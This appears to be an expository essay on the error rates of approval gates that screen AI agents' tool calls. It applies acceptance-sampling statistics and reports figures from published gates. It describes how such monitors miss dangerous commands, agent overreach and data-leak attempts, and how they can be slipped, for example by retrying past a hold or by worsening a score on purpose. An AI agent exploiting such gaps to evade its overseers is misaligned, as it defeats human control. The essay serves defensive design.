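# False holds and false passes in multi-threshold approval gates for AI agents

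## How a multi-threshold gate works and how it errs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as issuing a refund, changing a booking or deleting a file. Many systems use a *gate*, a rule that decides whether to pass or hold a proposed action (a *tool call*) before it runs. Passing means the action runs at once. Holding means any other outcome, such as refusing the action, sending the agent back to try again or referring the action to a person.

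A multi-threshold gate decides from several scores. Write $S_1,\dots,S_k$ for the scores of a proposed action, arranged so that a higher score means a safer action, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ for the thresholds. The gate passes the action only if

$$S_i \ge t_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,k.$$

Each score together with its threshold is a *check*, and a gate that passes an action only if every check passes it is *conjunctive*. A very high score on one check does not make up for failing another, so the gate holds a refund that fails the spending-limit check however certain the system is of the customer's identity. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) treats a mandatory check with an unknown result as failed. This seems the right reading of the conjunctive rule, because a score that nobody computed has not cleared its threshold.

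A multi-threshold gate makes a *false hold* when it stops an action that should have run, and a *false pass* when it lets through an action that should have been stopped. Raising any one threshold can only add holds, so it trades false passes for false holds. The two errors also build up across the gate's checks in different ways, depending on what the checks are for.

### Gates in use

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a gate that fits the definition. Before every tool call, compiled code runs three checks, starting with the least resource-intensive. First, the tool must be on an allowlist. Second, its impact, an integer from 0 for a read-only query to 2 for a deletion, must not exceed a ceiling, which is the lower of the current task's limit and the tool's cap. Third, an external service must approve this specific use, and a timeout counts as a refusal. The first and third checks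 give binary scores, and flipping the sign of the impact score puts the rule in the form above. If the agent tries to delete a temporary file when the ceiling is 1, the gate holds the deletion at the second check and never contacts the service.

The guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry platform, which are in preview for agents, work in much the same way but use classifiers instead of fixed rules. An operator attaches a set of controls, each for one risk, such as violent content or an attack hidden in a retrieved document, and can have them scan the tool call itself. Each control on harmful content has its own severity threshold. Any control that detects its risk can block the call on its own, so the gate is in effect conjunctive.

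Other designs combine vetoes with a weighted score. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes an architecture for agents that do jobs such as processing refunds. It scores six signals before each tool call. A match with a known injection phrase (text planted to hijack the agent) blocks the call immediately, and any forbidding rule in a separate policy layer also acts as a veto. But the agent's permissions also depend on a trust score, a weighted sum of five dimensions in which accuracy counts for 25% and efficiency for 15%. Only safety has its own minimum score, so good accuracy can make up for poor consistency, and the gate as a whole is not conjunctive.

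JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), departs from the definition in another way. It checks an agent's bookings and cancellations with code and with yes/no questions, which a separate model answers with probabilities. A question counts as failed only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. The rules can join the answers with "or" as well as "and", because a policy may accept any one of several grounds for a cancellation. After two holds, the agent's next proposal runs unchecked. This keeps the gate from blocking an agent forever, but it also lets through any agent that keeps trying.

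### Two error rates and two populations

The *false-hold rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the gate holds. The *false-pass rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it passes. They have different denominators, so estimating both requires a set of actions labelled acceptable and a set labelled unacceptable.

A single accuracy figure covering both acceptable and unacceptable actions is misleading when unacceptable actions are rare. Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is unacceptable. A gate that passes everything is right 99% of the time. A gate that catches every unacceptable action but holds 5% of the acceptable ones is right only about 95% of the time, so it scores lower.

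Measuring only one error rate can hide differences between controls. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* compares two ways of stopping a banking support agent from giving in to people who falsely claim authority: a more strongly worded prompt and a classifier acting as a gate. On the same 120 synthetic test cases, both reduced violations on impermissible requests to 0%, so a test made up only of coercive requests would have shown no difference between them. On permissible requests, where the typical violation is a refusal, the violation rate was 47% with the prompt and 27% with either the classifier or neither control.

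The most informative published figures for a gate in wide use come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a programming agent, and its auto mode replaces permission prompts with a two-stage classifier. A fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, screens each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Unlike a conjunctive gate, this one passes an action that clears either stage and holds it only if both stages flag it.

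As expected from that structure, adding the second stage reduced false holds and increased false passes. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the false-hold rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. The false-pass rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

The sizes of these sets affect how precise the measured rates are. Ordinary traffic readily supplies thousands of acceptable actions, but someone has to catch and label each real overreach. With 52 cases, a 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on which unacceptable actions are in the set, since the same pipeline missed 17% of one collection and 5.7% of the other. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026.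 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in one study and, after some hardening, 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built to defeat it. Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Because a false-pass rate depends on the mix of bad actions tested, a gate's operator has to ask whether that mix resembles what the agent will actually propose.

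Each check inside a gate can make the same two kinds of error as the gate itself. Its *alarm rate* $h_i$ is the share of acceptable actions that it would hold on its own. Its *miss rate* $m_i$ is the share of the unacceptable actions it targets that it lets through. A designer wants to know how the gate's two error rates follow from the $h_i$ and $m_i$.

### Separate requirements and repeated checks

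A refund agent's gate might have three checks: the refund is authorised, it goes to the right customer, and the amount is within the limit. These are *separate requirements*. A refund that fails any one of them is unacceptable, and each requirement has only one check. A refund to the wrong customer may still be authorised and within the limit, in which case only the customer check can stop it.

If all three checks instead look for the same fault, they are *repeated checks*. For example, three classifiers might each estimate whether the recipient is the wrong person. A false pass then happens only if all three miss the fault, so the false-pass rate can be far lower, even with the same rule $S_i \ge t_i$ and the same thresholds.

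A single gate can combine separate requirements with repeated checks. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built such a gate for agents that act on what they see on a screen. Each type of action has a list of conditions. A click, for instance, requires that the button exists at the stated position, that it matches the task and that its source is safe. These are separate requirements, because the gate allows the action only if evidence above a threshold supports every condition. The repeated checks occur within a single condition, where several verifiers may supply evidence: one reads the page's underlying code, another reads text from the screenshot, and a third reads the description that the page provides for screen readers. A verifier helps only if it finds evidence on the condition, and Zhang and colleagues note that when just one does, there is no corroboration.

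### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

Start with false holds. A conjunctive gate holds an acceptable action if at least one check raises an alarm. That happens at least as often as the most alarm-prone check goes off, and at most as often as all the alarms added together:

$$\max_i h_i \;\le\; \text{false-hold rate} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i h_i\Big).$$

The upper limit follows from Boole's inequality (the union bound). The gate's rate equals the lower limit when the most alarm-prone check raises an alarm on every action that any other check does, and the upper limit when no two checks raise an alarm on the same action. If the checks err independently, the rate is $1-\prod_i(1-h_i)$. These results apply to both designs because they concern only acceptable actions.

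For repeated checks, a false pass requires every check to miss, so it cannot be more common than the rarest miss. The lower limit comes from counting catches. The checks catch the fault with probabilities $1-m_i$, and if their catches overlap as little as possible they cover as many of the bad actions as they can:

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i m_i-(k-1)\Big) \;\le\; \text{false-pass rate} \;\le\; \min_i m_i.$$

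These are Fréchet's bounds. Under mutual independence, the rate is the product $\prod_i m_i$. Zhang and colleagues state this product as an upper bound under *pairwise* independence, meaning that any two verifiers err independently of each other. That is enough for two verifiers but not for three, because all three can still fail together more often than the product allows. For three, only the product of the two smallest miss rates is a safe upper bound. Zhang and colleagues add that the full product underestimates the rate when an attacker controls several channels at once.

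When the checks test separate requirements, an action that fails only requirement $j$ passes only if check $j$ misses and no other check raises a false alarm. Its pass rate is therefore at most $m_j$, whatever the dependence between the checks, and is $m_j\prod_{i\ne j}(1-h_i)$ if they are independent. The other checks lower this rate only through their false alarms. An action that fails several requirements passes only if all the corresponding checks miss, so its pass rate is at most the smallest of their miss rates. Zhang and colleagues instead use the sum of the verifier error rates over the unsupported conditions as the bound. Their bound is valid but looser than necessary, because their gate allows the action only if every one of those conditions gets false support. The false-pass rate of the whole gate is the average over the kinds of failure that occur, weighted by how common each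 is.

If the existing thresholds stay fixed, adding a check to a conjunctive gate can never raise the false-pass rate or lower the false-hold rate. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, use this to justify letting a language model judge an agent's finished work. The judge is joined by "and" to a deterministic check, so however bad or easily fooled it is, it cannot cause a false acceptance that the deterministic check alone would have avoided. Their software does not allow any other way of combining the two. The guarantee no longer applies if someone then loosens the old thresholds to offset the new check's holds.

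### The refund agent in numbers

In a simple model of the refund gate, an acceptable refund's score on each check follows $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A refund that fails a requirement scores $N(-3,1)$ on the check for that requirement and $N(0,1)$ on the others. All three thresholds are −1.645. An acceptable refund scores below the threshold on a given check 5% of the time, so $h = 5\%$. A refund that fails a requirement passes the check for it only if it scores at least 1.355 standard deviations above its mean of −3, which happens 8.8% of the time, so $m = 8.8\%$.

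| Case | Lowest possible | Under independence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate holds an acceptable refund | 5% | 14.3% | 15% |
| Gate passes a refund that fails one requirement | 0% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Gate passes a refund that fails two requirements | 0% | 0.73% | 8.8% |
| Three checks for one fault all miss it | 0% | 0.07% | 8.8% |

Three checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, may together hold one acceptable refund in seven. In the separate-requirements design, the checks cover three different faults, and the chance of missing any one fault stays close to the 8.8% miss rate of its own check. The repeated design has the same false-hold rate, but all three checks look for one fault, and detection could be anywhere from near-perfect to no better than with a single check.

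Assuming independence is fairly harmless for false holds here. It gives a rate of 14.3%, close to the top of the possible range, so if the alarms tend to fall on the same odd-looking refunds, the true rate is lower and the designer has been cautious. For repeated checks, the same assumption gives a rate near the bottom of the range, and the true rate could be 130 times higher. Adding checks widens the gap, because the product of the miss rates keeps shrinking while the upper bound stays at 8.8%. The true rate rises from the product towards that bound when misses tend to occur together, as they may when several classifiers read the same misleading text.

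Every figure in the table assumes that at least one check tests for the fault. A refund that is authorised, within the limit and headed to the right customer, but for goods the customer never sent back, scores like an acceptable refund on all three checks. Under independence it passes 86% of the time and is otherwise held only by chance. Gaps like this are large in practice. *Think Before You Act* found that, of 101 incorrect airline calls in a labelled set of 260, 42 failed none of the gate's questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. Zabolotnii tested a conjunctive gate for coding agents on cases written blind by another vendor's model, and the gate admitted 35 of 79 planted faults. A well-tuned weighted sum of the same signals also admitted 35, because neither rule had a detector for the faults it missed.

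## The case for testing every requirement at the full error level

The owner of the refund agent might want its gate to pass at most 5% of unacceptable refunds. With three separate requirements, the owner can aim for this by setting each check to miss at most 5% of the refunds that fail its own requirement. The limit doesn't need to be stricter to allow for having three checks, although extra tests usually bring extra chances of error. A refund to the wrong customer has to get past the customer check, and the other two checks can only make it less likely to pass the gate. The statistician Roger Berger proved the general result in 1980, for the inspection of manufactured goods.

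### Nine standards for upholstery fabric

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) uses an American specification for woven upholstery fabric as its example. The specification sets nine standards, and fabric that fails any one of them is unacceptable. The fabric must have a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and a tear strength of at least 6 pounds, withstand 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and neither shrink by more than 5% nor stretch by more than 2%. Its colour must resist water, dry rubbing, wet rubbing and light, and it must pass a flammability test.

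When a buyer measures only some samples, the *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting fabric that misses a standard, and the *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting fabric that meets all nine standards. These correspond to a gate's false passes and false holds, respectively.

Write $\theta$ for the true properties of the fabric, such as its mean breaking strength, and $\Theta_i$ for the set of values of $\theta$ at which requirement $i$ fails. The buyer starts from the null hypothesis that at least one requirement fails and accepts the fabric only if the data refute it:

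$$H_0:\ \theta\in\Theta_1\cup\dots\cup\Theta_k \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \theta\in\Theta_1^c\cap\dots\cap\Theta_k^c .$$

A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means accepting bad fabric. A test has *level* $\alpha$ if the probability of that error is at most $\alpha$ for every $\theta$ in the null hypothesis. Berger's procedure runs a separate level-$\alpha$ test on each requirement and accepts the fabric only if every test rejects the hypothesis that its requirement is unmet. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test* because the null hypothesis is a union of sets and the rule for accepting the fabric is an intersection.

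The proof that the joint test also has level $\alpha$ takes one line. Let $R_i$ be the event that test $i$ finds requirement $i$ met. Any unacceptable fabric fails at least one requirement, say requirement $j$. Then

$$P_\theta(R_1\cap\dots\cap R_k)\ \le\ P_\theta(R_j)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The first inequality holds because the tests cannot all succeed more often than test $j$ does, and the second because test $j$ has level $\alpha$. The argument never uses the joint distribution of the measurements, so it holds whatever the correlation between them. Berger valued this because a realistic joint model of the nine fabric measurements would be very hard to write down. Some are continuous, some are counts, and several are probably correlated. Testing each property separately is comparatively easy.

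The advice to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows, for example by dividing $\alpha$ by that number (the Bonferroni correction), applies to decisions that a single success can trigger. Rubin (2026) explains in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that there are $k$ opportunities to wrongly reject the null hypothesis when any one of $k$ significant results is enough to reject it, but only one opportunity when all $k$ results must be significant.

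### The worst case is a single near miss

An upper limit of $\alpha$ would be of little use if the true error rate were always far below it, because the buyer would then be rejecting good fabric for nothing. Berger showed that under mild conditions the limit is exact. Consider fabric that just fails requirement 1 and is excellent in every other respect. Test 1 wrongly accepts it with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other tests succeeds with probability close to 1. Since

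$$P_\theta(R_1\cap\dots\cap R_k)\ \ge\ P_\theta(R_1)-\sum_{j\ge2}\big(1-P_\theta(R_j)\big),$$

the probability of accepting the fabric approaches $\alpha$ as the other properties improve. The proof needs each test to have an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ at its own limit, and a success rate that depends only on its own property and approaches 1 as that property improves.

The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* gives a version with two standards for fabric. Mean breaking strength must exceed 50 pounds, and the probability of passing a flammability test must exceed 0.95. The buyer measures strength 58 times, applies a standard 5% test to the mean, and requires all 58 pieces in the flammability test to pass. Fabric with a flammability pass rate of exactly 0.95 meets the flammability requirement with probability $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%. If the fabric is also extremely strong, it almost always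 passes the strength test, so the buyer accepts it about 5% of the time. If it sits exactly at both limits and the two tests err independently, the buyer accepts it only about 0.25% of the time. The buyer is therefore most likely to accept substandard fabric when it has only one marginal fault.

Standards with both an upper and a lower limit can violate the condition. Under the shrinkage standard, for example, the best fabric lies somewhere in the middle of the permitted range, and even that fabric sometimes fails a test based on a fixed number of noisy measurements. False alarms have the same effect in a gate, so the refund gate passes slightly fewer single-fault refunds than expected from the miss rate of one check.

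### Lehmann's optimality result

The procedure controls the consumer's risk, and an older theorem shows that no other rule in a large class can control it equally well while rejecting less good fabric. The theorem comes from Lehmann (1952). *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* mainly concerns the opposite null hypothesis, that every parameter is at or below its limit, but Berger noticed that this theorem covers the acceptance problem.

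The theorem concerns *monotone* rules. A rule is monotone if, whenever it accepts a product, it also accepts any product that scores at least as high on every test. Among deterministic monotone rules of level $\alpha$, Berger's procedure gives each acceptable product the highest probability of being accepted, which makes it *uniformly most powerful* in that class.

A monotone rule that keeps to level $\alpha$ cannot accept anything that Berger's procedure rejects. Suppose it accepted a product whose score on test 1 was $y_1$, a value below the usual threshold. It would then have to accept every product that scored at least as high on all the tests. A second product that just fails requirement 1 but far exceeds the other requirements would almost always match or beat the first product's scores on the other tests, so the rule would accept it about as often as its score on test 1 exceeded $y_1$.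 The probability of that is greater than $\alpha$, because the usual threshold gives exactly $\alpha$ and $y_1$ is lower.

Lehmann's result requires stricter conditions than the level guarantee does. Every parameter must have a one-sided standard, and the distribution of each score must depend only on its own parameter. Each score must approach the top of its range as its parameter does, and that range must not depend on the parameters. Improving the parameters must never make a monotone rule less likely to accept. Berger gives independent $t$-statistics for normal means as an example that meets these conditions. A weighted sum of scores with positive weights is also monotone, so under these conditions it can hold fewer acceptable products than the simple procedure only by exceeding the error limit for some unacceptable ones.

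### From fabric to agent actions

For an agent's gate, the null hypothesis is that the proposed action fails at least one requirement, and rejecting that hypothesis means letting the action run. If each check passes at most $\alpha$ of the actions that fail its requirement, then for each requirement, the gate passes at most $\alpha$ of the actions that fail it, with no correction for the number of checks.

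An unnecessary correction causes more false holds. In the refund model, lowering each check's miss rate from 8.8% to 5% means raising the thresholds from −1.645 to −1.355. Each check then raises an alarm on 8.8% of acceptable refunds, and if the alarms are independent, the gate holds 24% of them. Dividing the 5% by three as well would tighten the limit to 1.7%, which the owner never asked for, and the gate would hold 47% of acceptable refunds.

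The limit applies to each requirement's failures taken separately, and the pooled false-pass rate can be higher. Suppose 100 refunds go to the wrong customer, 100 are over the limit, and another 100 have both faults. Each of the two checks has 200 targets and misses 10 of them, which is 5%. If all those misses fall on refunds with a single fault, and the other check raises no alarm on them, the gate passes 20 of the 300 unacceptable refunds, or 6.7%. In general,

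$$\text{false-pass rate}\ \le\ \alpha\times(\text{average number of requirements that an unacceptable action fails}).$$

Berger's proof does not have this problem because it considers one fixed $\theta$ at a time instead of averaging over different products. A designer can get the same protection by measuring each check on actions that fail only the requirement it tests, and making sure that for each combination of faults, at least one check has a miss rate of at most $\alpha$.

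Averaging causes a more serious problem within a single requirement. Level $\alpha$ in Berger's sense limits the chance of passing to $\alpha$ for every unacceptable product, including the hardest to detect. A measured miss rate is an average over whatever bad actions the test set contains. Suppose that 95% of misdirected refunds go to strangers and the customer check catches them all, while 5% go to a relative with the same surname and address and the check misses them all. The average miss rate is 5%, but the check would miss every mistake by an agent whose mistakes all involve such relatives. Auto mode's uneven miss rates show that such differences occur in practice. The theorem still applies if the designer treats each known subtype as its own case and requires $\alpha$ in every one, but this doesn't protect against subtypes that nobody has thought of.

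The fabric buyer can also reduce both risks at once by measuring more pieces, because Berger's tests concern parameters of a whole production run, and more measurements give more precise estimates of them. A gate gets only one action and one score per check. Running the same check again helps only if its errors change between runs, and a check that fails to detect a forged approval will probably fail every time. Rubin notes that a Type I error rate covers random sampling error under an assumed model, not systematic errors of measurement or method. Many of a gate's misses are probably systematic, so the $\alpha$ in an agent system is an empirical claim about a detector, with much less theory behind it than the $\alpha$ of a $t$-test.

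Despite these differences, I think the result is still useful to designers. It shows that the number of separate requirements is not in itself a reason to make each check stricter, though it doesn't establish that any particular check has a miss rate of 5%.

### What the rule costs

Requiring success on every test means rejecting some good candidates, and clinical trials offer the best-studied example. For some disorders, regulators accept a drug only if it shows a significant effect on each of several outcomes, known as *co-primary endpoints*. Kunz, Stallard and colleagues (2016), in *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, list migraine, arthritis, Alzheimer's disease, depression and multiple sclerosis among these disorders. Each endpoint must pass a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, with no correction for the number of endpoints.

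A trial's *power* is the probability that it succeeds when the drug works, so one minus the power corresponds to a gate's false-hold rate. With two independent endpoints and 80% power on each, the joint power is $0.8\times0.8=64\%$. Raising the joint power to 80% requires 89.4% power on each endpoint, which takes about 31% more patients if the test statistics are normally distributed. Kunz and colleagues point out that such an increase may be impossible for a rare disease. With nine independent endpoints, the same as the number of standards for the fabric, and 80% power on each, the joint power would be 13%.

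Positive correlation between endpoints reduces the loss of power, because a trial that does well on one endpoint tends to do well on the others. For two normally distributed test statistics with 80% power each, the joint power rises from 64% at zero correlation to 69% at a correlation of 0.5, 73% at 0.8, and 80% if the two always agree.

Correlation cannot lift the joint power above that of the weakest test. In *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics*, Sørensen, Blanche and colleagues (2026) plan a heart-disease trial with four endpoints, whose separate powers are 90%, 90%, 82% and 43%. The 43% is for cardiovascular death, the rarest of the four outcomes. If the tests were independent, all four would succeed together 28% of the time. Perfect correlation would raise this only to 43%. The real value should lie in between, since every endpoint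 counts cardiovascular deaths and the tests share much of their data. Similarly, a gate's false-hold rate cannot be lower than the highest alarm rate among its checks, so the check with that rate is the first to look at.

Researchers can also gain power by testing a different hypothesis. *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (2025) ranked seven methods for trials with two endpoints by average power. The joint test came fourth, ahead of the Bonferroni correction and behind a test on a weighted combination of the endpoints. The study still suggests that the joint test may be worth the lost power, since it is the only one of the seven that tests whether the treatment works on both endpoints.

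### The objection that the test is too conservative

Berger's limit is exact for a single near miss, but the error rate can be far lower for other kinds of failure. Perlman and Wu (1999) show the extreme case in *The Emperor's New Tests*, where all $p$ requirements just fail, the measurements are independent, and the test wrongly accepts with probability $\alpha^p$. At $\alpha=5\%$, that is 0.25% for two requirements and about two in a trillion for nine. Yang, Moerbeek and colleagues (2022) also call full-level thresholds conservative in *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints*, although they use them.

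The gap matters most where multiple failures are common. *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (2021) discusses an example from mediation analysis, which asks whether a treatment works through an intermediate variable. The effect is the product of two links, from treatment to intermediate and from intermediate to outcome, so it is zero if either link is missing. When both are missing, the joint test hardly ever errs, and a researcher who knew this in advance could use a much more lenient test, but the researcher does not know which case applies.

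Several statisticians responded by building tests that keep the same worst-case error rate and accept good products more often. Berger himself did so in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* (1988). *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) describes the version that is easiest to follow, for two independent requirements. Each requirement gets a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the requirement only just fails. The ordinary procedure at $\alpha=5\%$ accepts if both p-values are at most 0.05. The new test divides the range from 0 to 0.5 into ten bands of width 0.05 and accepts if both p-values fall in the same band.

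The worst-case error rate stays at 5%. If requirement 1 just fails, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 0.05 probability of landing in the same band as the second p-value, whichever band that is. The new test accepts everything the old one does and more, so its power is higher everywhere. In one case with samples of 40 and 2 measurements, power rose from 3.3% to 7.8%.

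But the new test accepts a product with p-values of 0.48 and 0.47, which are almost no evidence that either requirement holds, and rejects one with p-values of 0.01 and 0.06. Something like this is unavoidable where Lehmann's theorem applies, because a test can then beat the simple procedure only by giving up monotonicity. In a gate, a non-monotone rule could hold an action for scores in different bands but let it through if one of those scores got worse, and an attacker would soon learn to worsen a score on purpose.

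The gains also come mostly in cases where they are least useful. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) extended the approach to correlated measurements and tabulated its power at a worst-case error rate of 10%. With a correlation of about 0.1, power rose from 5.9% to 10.6% for products only slightly better than the standards. For clearly better products it rose from 63.3% to 64.3%, and for the best products it did not rise at all. The improvements were much larger when the two measurements had a strong negative correlation, and the room for improvement shrinks as the correlation becomes more positive.

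Perlman and Wu reject the whole programme. They point out that because the new tests accept more often, their error rates are higher for every unacceptable product, even if no rate exceeds $\alpha$. With one of Berger's tests, an analyst can conclude that all the true means are positive when every sample mean is negative. Berger had already described that test as counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest.

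The dispute was sharpest over bioequivalence, or whether two versions of a drug act alike. A regulator wants evidence that the difference between them lies within two limits, and the usual method tests each limit separately at the full error level. With noisy data, the two tests hardly ever both succeed. According to Perlman and Wu, Berger and Hsu complained in 1996 of this lack of power and built a stronger test with the same worst-case error rate. *Familial inference* (2022) cites their test as an example of how to improve a conservative intersection-union test. A later refinement by other statisticians allowed some drugs to pass as equivalent on data with an arbitrarily large standard deviation. In a published comment on Berger and Hsu, the statistician Donald Schuirmann called tests with that property unacceptable. Berger and Hsu had defended size and power as "more fundamental than 'intuition'",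 while Perlman and Wu thought the answer to noisy data was to collect more data.

For gates, I find Perlman and Wu's position much more persuasive. A check that provides almost no information about a requirement should not help an action pass. Zabolotnii's rule that an unknown result counts as a failure follows the same principle.

### Raising the level of each test

A simpler response is to keep the all-must-pass rule and loosen every test by raising its $\alpha$. Rubin cites a 2021 proposal by Francis and Thunell to do this to make up for the joint test's low power. The resulting rule is still monotone and easy to explain, but it loses the guarantee for single faults.

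How much protection is lost by loosening each check depends on which failures the designer plans for. Suppose the owner of the refund gate wants a 5% false-pass rate for refunds that fail all three requirements, and the checks miss independently. Each check may then miss $0.05^{1/3}$, or 37%, of its targets. In the refund model, this lowers the gate's false-hold rate for honest customers from 24% to about 1%, but it also lets through more than a third of refunds whose only fault is the wrong recipient. With nine requirements, the same calculation would let each check miss 72% of its targets.

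Intermediate choices are possible, but they require knowing how often failures occur together and how the checks' errors correlate, which Berger's procedure does not. Correlations are easy to get wrong. Kunz and colleagues simulated trials in which two measurements had a correlation of −0.8 within each treatment group. When they estimated it from two groups of six patients with different means, without separating the groups, the average estimate was −0.41. A designer who computes the correlation between two checks' scores on good and bad actions together risks the same mistake.

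Raising $\alpha$ makes sense only if unacceptable actions rarely have just one fault, and someone would have to establish that from labelled examples. The refund agent example is a reason to doubt it, because an agent that confuses two customers may well get everything else right.

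## The case for correcting for the number of checks

Testing each requirement at the full level limits how many bad refunds get through, but not how many good ones the gate stops. An owner who worries more about honest customers might ask the gate to hold at most 5% of acceptable refunds. But three independent checks that each hold 5% of them would together hold 14.3%.

Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm among a set of tests the *family-wise error rate*. For a conjunctive gate, this is exactly the false-hold rate:

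$$\text{false-hold rate}=P(S_i<t_i\ \text{for at least one } i \mid \text{the action is acceptable}).$$

An owner with a limit on false holds needs to correct for the number of checks. The correction lowers the thresholds, which makes every check easier for the agent to pass.

### One rule, two tests

Berger's intersection-union test starts from the assumption that the action fails at least one requirement. The gate's all-must-pass rule also works as a test of the opposite assumption, that the action meets every requirement. A single alarm is then enough to reject the assumption and hold the action. This is a *union-intersection test*, because its null hypothesis is an intersection and its rejection rule is a union.

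| | Limiting false passes | Limiting false holds |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | At least one requirement fails | Every requirement is met |
| What rejects it | Every check passes the action | Any check raises an alarm |
| Type of test | Intersection-union | Union-intersection |
| Enough to keep the error at $\alpha$ | Each miss rate is at most $\alpha$ | The alarm rates add up to at most $\alpha$ |

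Drug trials can require success on any one endpoint or on all of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) considers a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of a false success on each endpoint. If success on any one endpoint is enough, the overall chance of a false success is about 5% with two independent endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten. If the drug has to succeed on all of them, the overall chance doesn't rise above 2.5%, so no correction is needed.

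When there is a real effect, "at least one" is also much easier to satisfy than "all". McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model*, took four outcomes from a lupus trial and calculated how many patients would give an 80% chance of success. They needed 37 patients per group if one outcome was enough, even after correction, and 325 if all four had to succeed. A gate holds an agent if at least one check fails and passes it only if all of them succeed.

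The two names are easy to mix up. In a blog exchange with the statistician Stephen Senn, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple"*, Berger corrected readers who had credited him with the union-intersection method. He explained that that method, unlike his own, requires each test to have an error rate below $\alpha$ for the overall test to have an error rate of $\alpha$.

Confusing false holds with false passes leads to correcting the wrong error. Dividing the miss rates by three raises the thresholds, which is why the refund gate held 47% of acceptable refunds. Correcting for false holds lowers the thresholds.

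*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) criticises correcting whenever there are several tests, regardless of what the researcher concludes from them. It recommends correcting for a claim about the intersection null hypothesis, but not for separate claims about individual hypotheses. A gate could follow the same rule by holding refunds at the corrected thresholds and logging each check's alarms at the uncorrected ones, so that the log also records suspicious refunds the gate let through.

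### Dividing the false-hold budget

Let $a$ be the largest false-hold rate the owner will accept. The *Bonferroni* method sets each of the $k$ checks to raise an alarm on a fraction $a/k$ of acceptable actions. By the union bound, the gate then holds at most a fraction $a$ of acceptable actions, however the checks depend on each other. The false-hold rate reaches $a$ only if no two checks ever raise an alarm on the same acceptable action. With three independent checks and a 5% limit, the gate holds 4.9% of acceptable actions, so the method leaves very little of the allowed rate unused.

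The shares don't have to be equal. The FDA allows weights that add up to one, as long as researchers fix them in advance. If the owner thinks refunds to the wrong customer are the worst fault, the customer check could have an alarm rate of 3% and the other two 1% each. In the refund model, the customer check would then miss 13.2% of its targets, and the other two would each miss 25%.

A check that never raises a false alarm needs no share of the false-alarm budget. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on verifying agents' shell commands and code edits before they run, separates exact checks, such as syntax checks, from softer ones that can be wrong. If the refund gate compared the amount with a fixed limit, only the other two checks would share the 5%, at 2.5% each. Each would have a miss rate of 14.9%, compared with 19.2% if the 5% were divided among all three.

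The *Šidák* method assumes independence and solves $1-(1-h)^k=a$ for the alarm rate:

$$h=1-(1-a)^{1/k}.$$

With three checks and a 5% budget, the Šidák correction allows each check a false-alarm rate of 1.695%, barely more than Bonferroni's 1.667%. It is exact if the alarms are independent and conservative if acceptable actions that pass some checks are more likely to pass the others too. It can exceed the budget if alarms tend to fall on different actions, but the overall rate can't be higher than the sum of the individual rates, which is 5.09% for three checks and stays below 5.13% for any number of checks. The choice between Bonferroni and Šidák therefore hardly matters for a gate.

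Wrong estimates of false alarm rates do much more damage than wrong assumptions about dependence between checks. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had language models judge a set of agent actions that included 379 acceptable ones. In an early collection, three Claude models raised 4, 6 and 9 false alarms. By the union bound, a gate that needed approval from all three would have held at most 19 acceptable actions (5.0%), however much those alarms overlapped. When Yang ran the same recorded model versions again under different collection conditions, the judge that had raised 6 false alarms raised 76, enough on its own to make the gate hold 20% of the acceptable actions.

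Alarm rates measured on other kinds of text can be just as misleading. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated detectors that look for planted instructions in the data an agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on another. No allocation formula can keep a gate within its budget when the alarm rates are this far off, so the owner has to keep measuring them on the agent's own traffic.

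### Using the correlation between checks

Bonferroni overcorrects when the checks raise alarms on the same acceptable actions. If all three checks always agreed, they would amount to one check, and dividing the budget by three would leave two-thirds of it unused.

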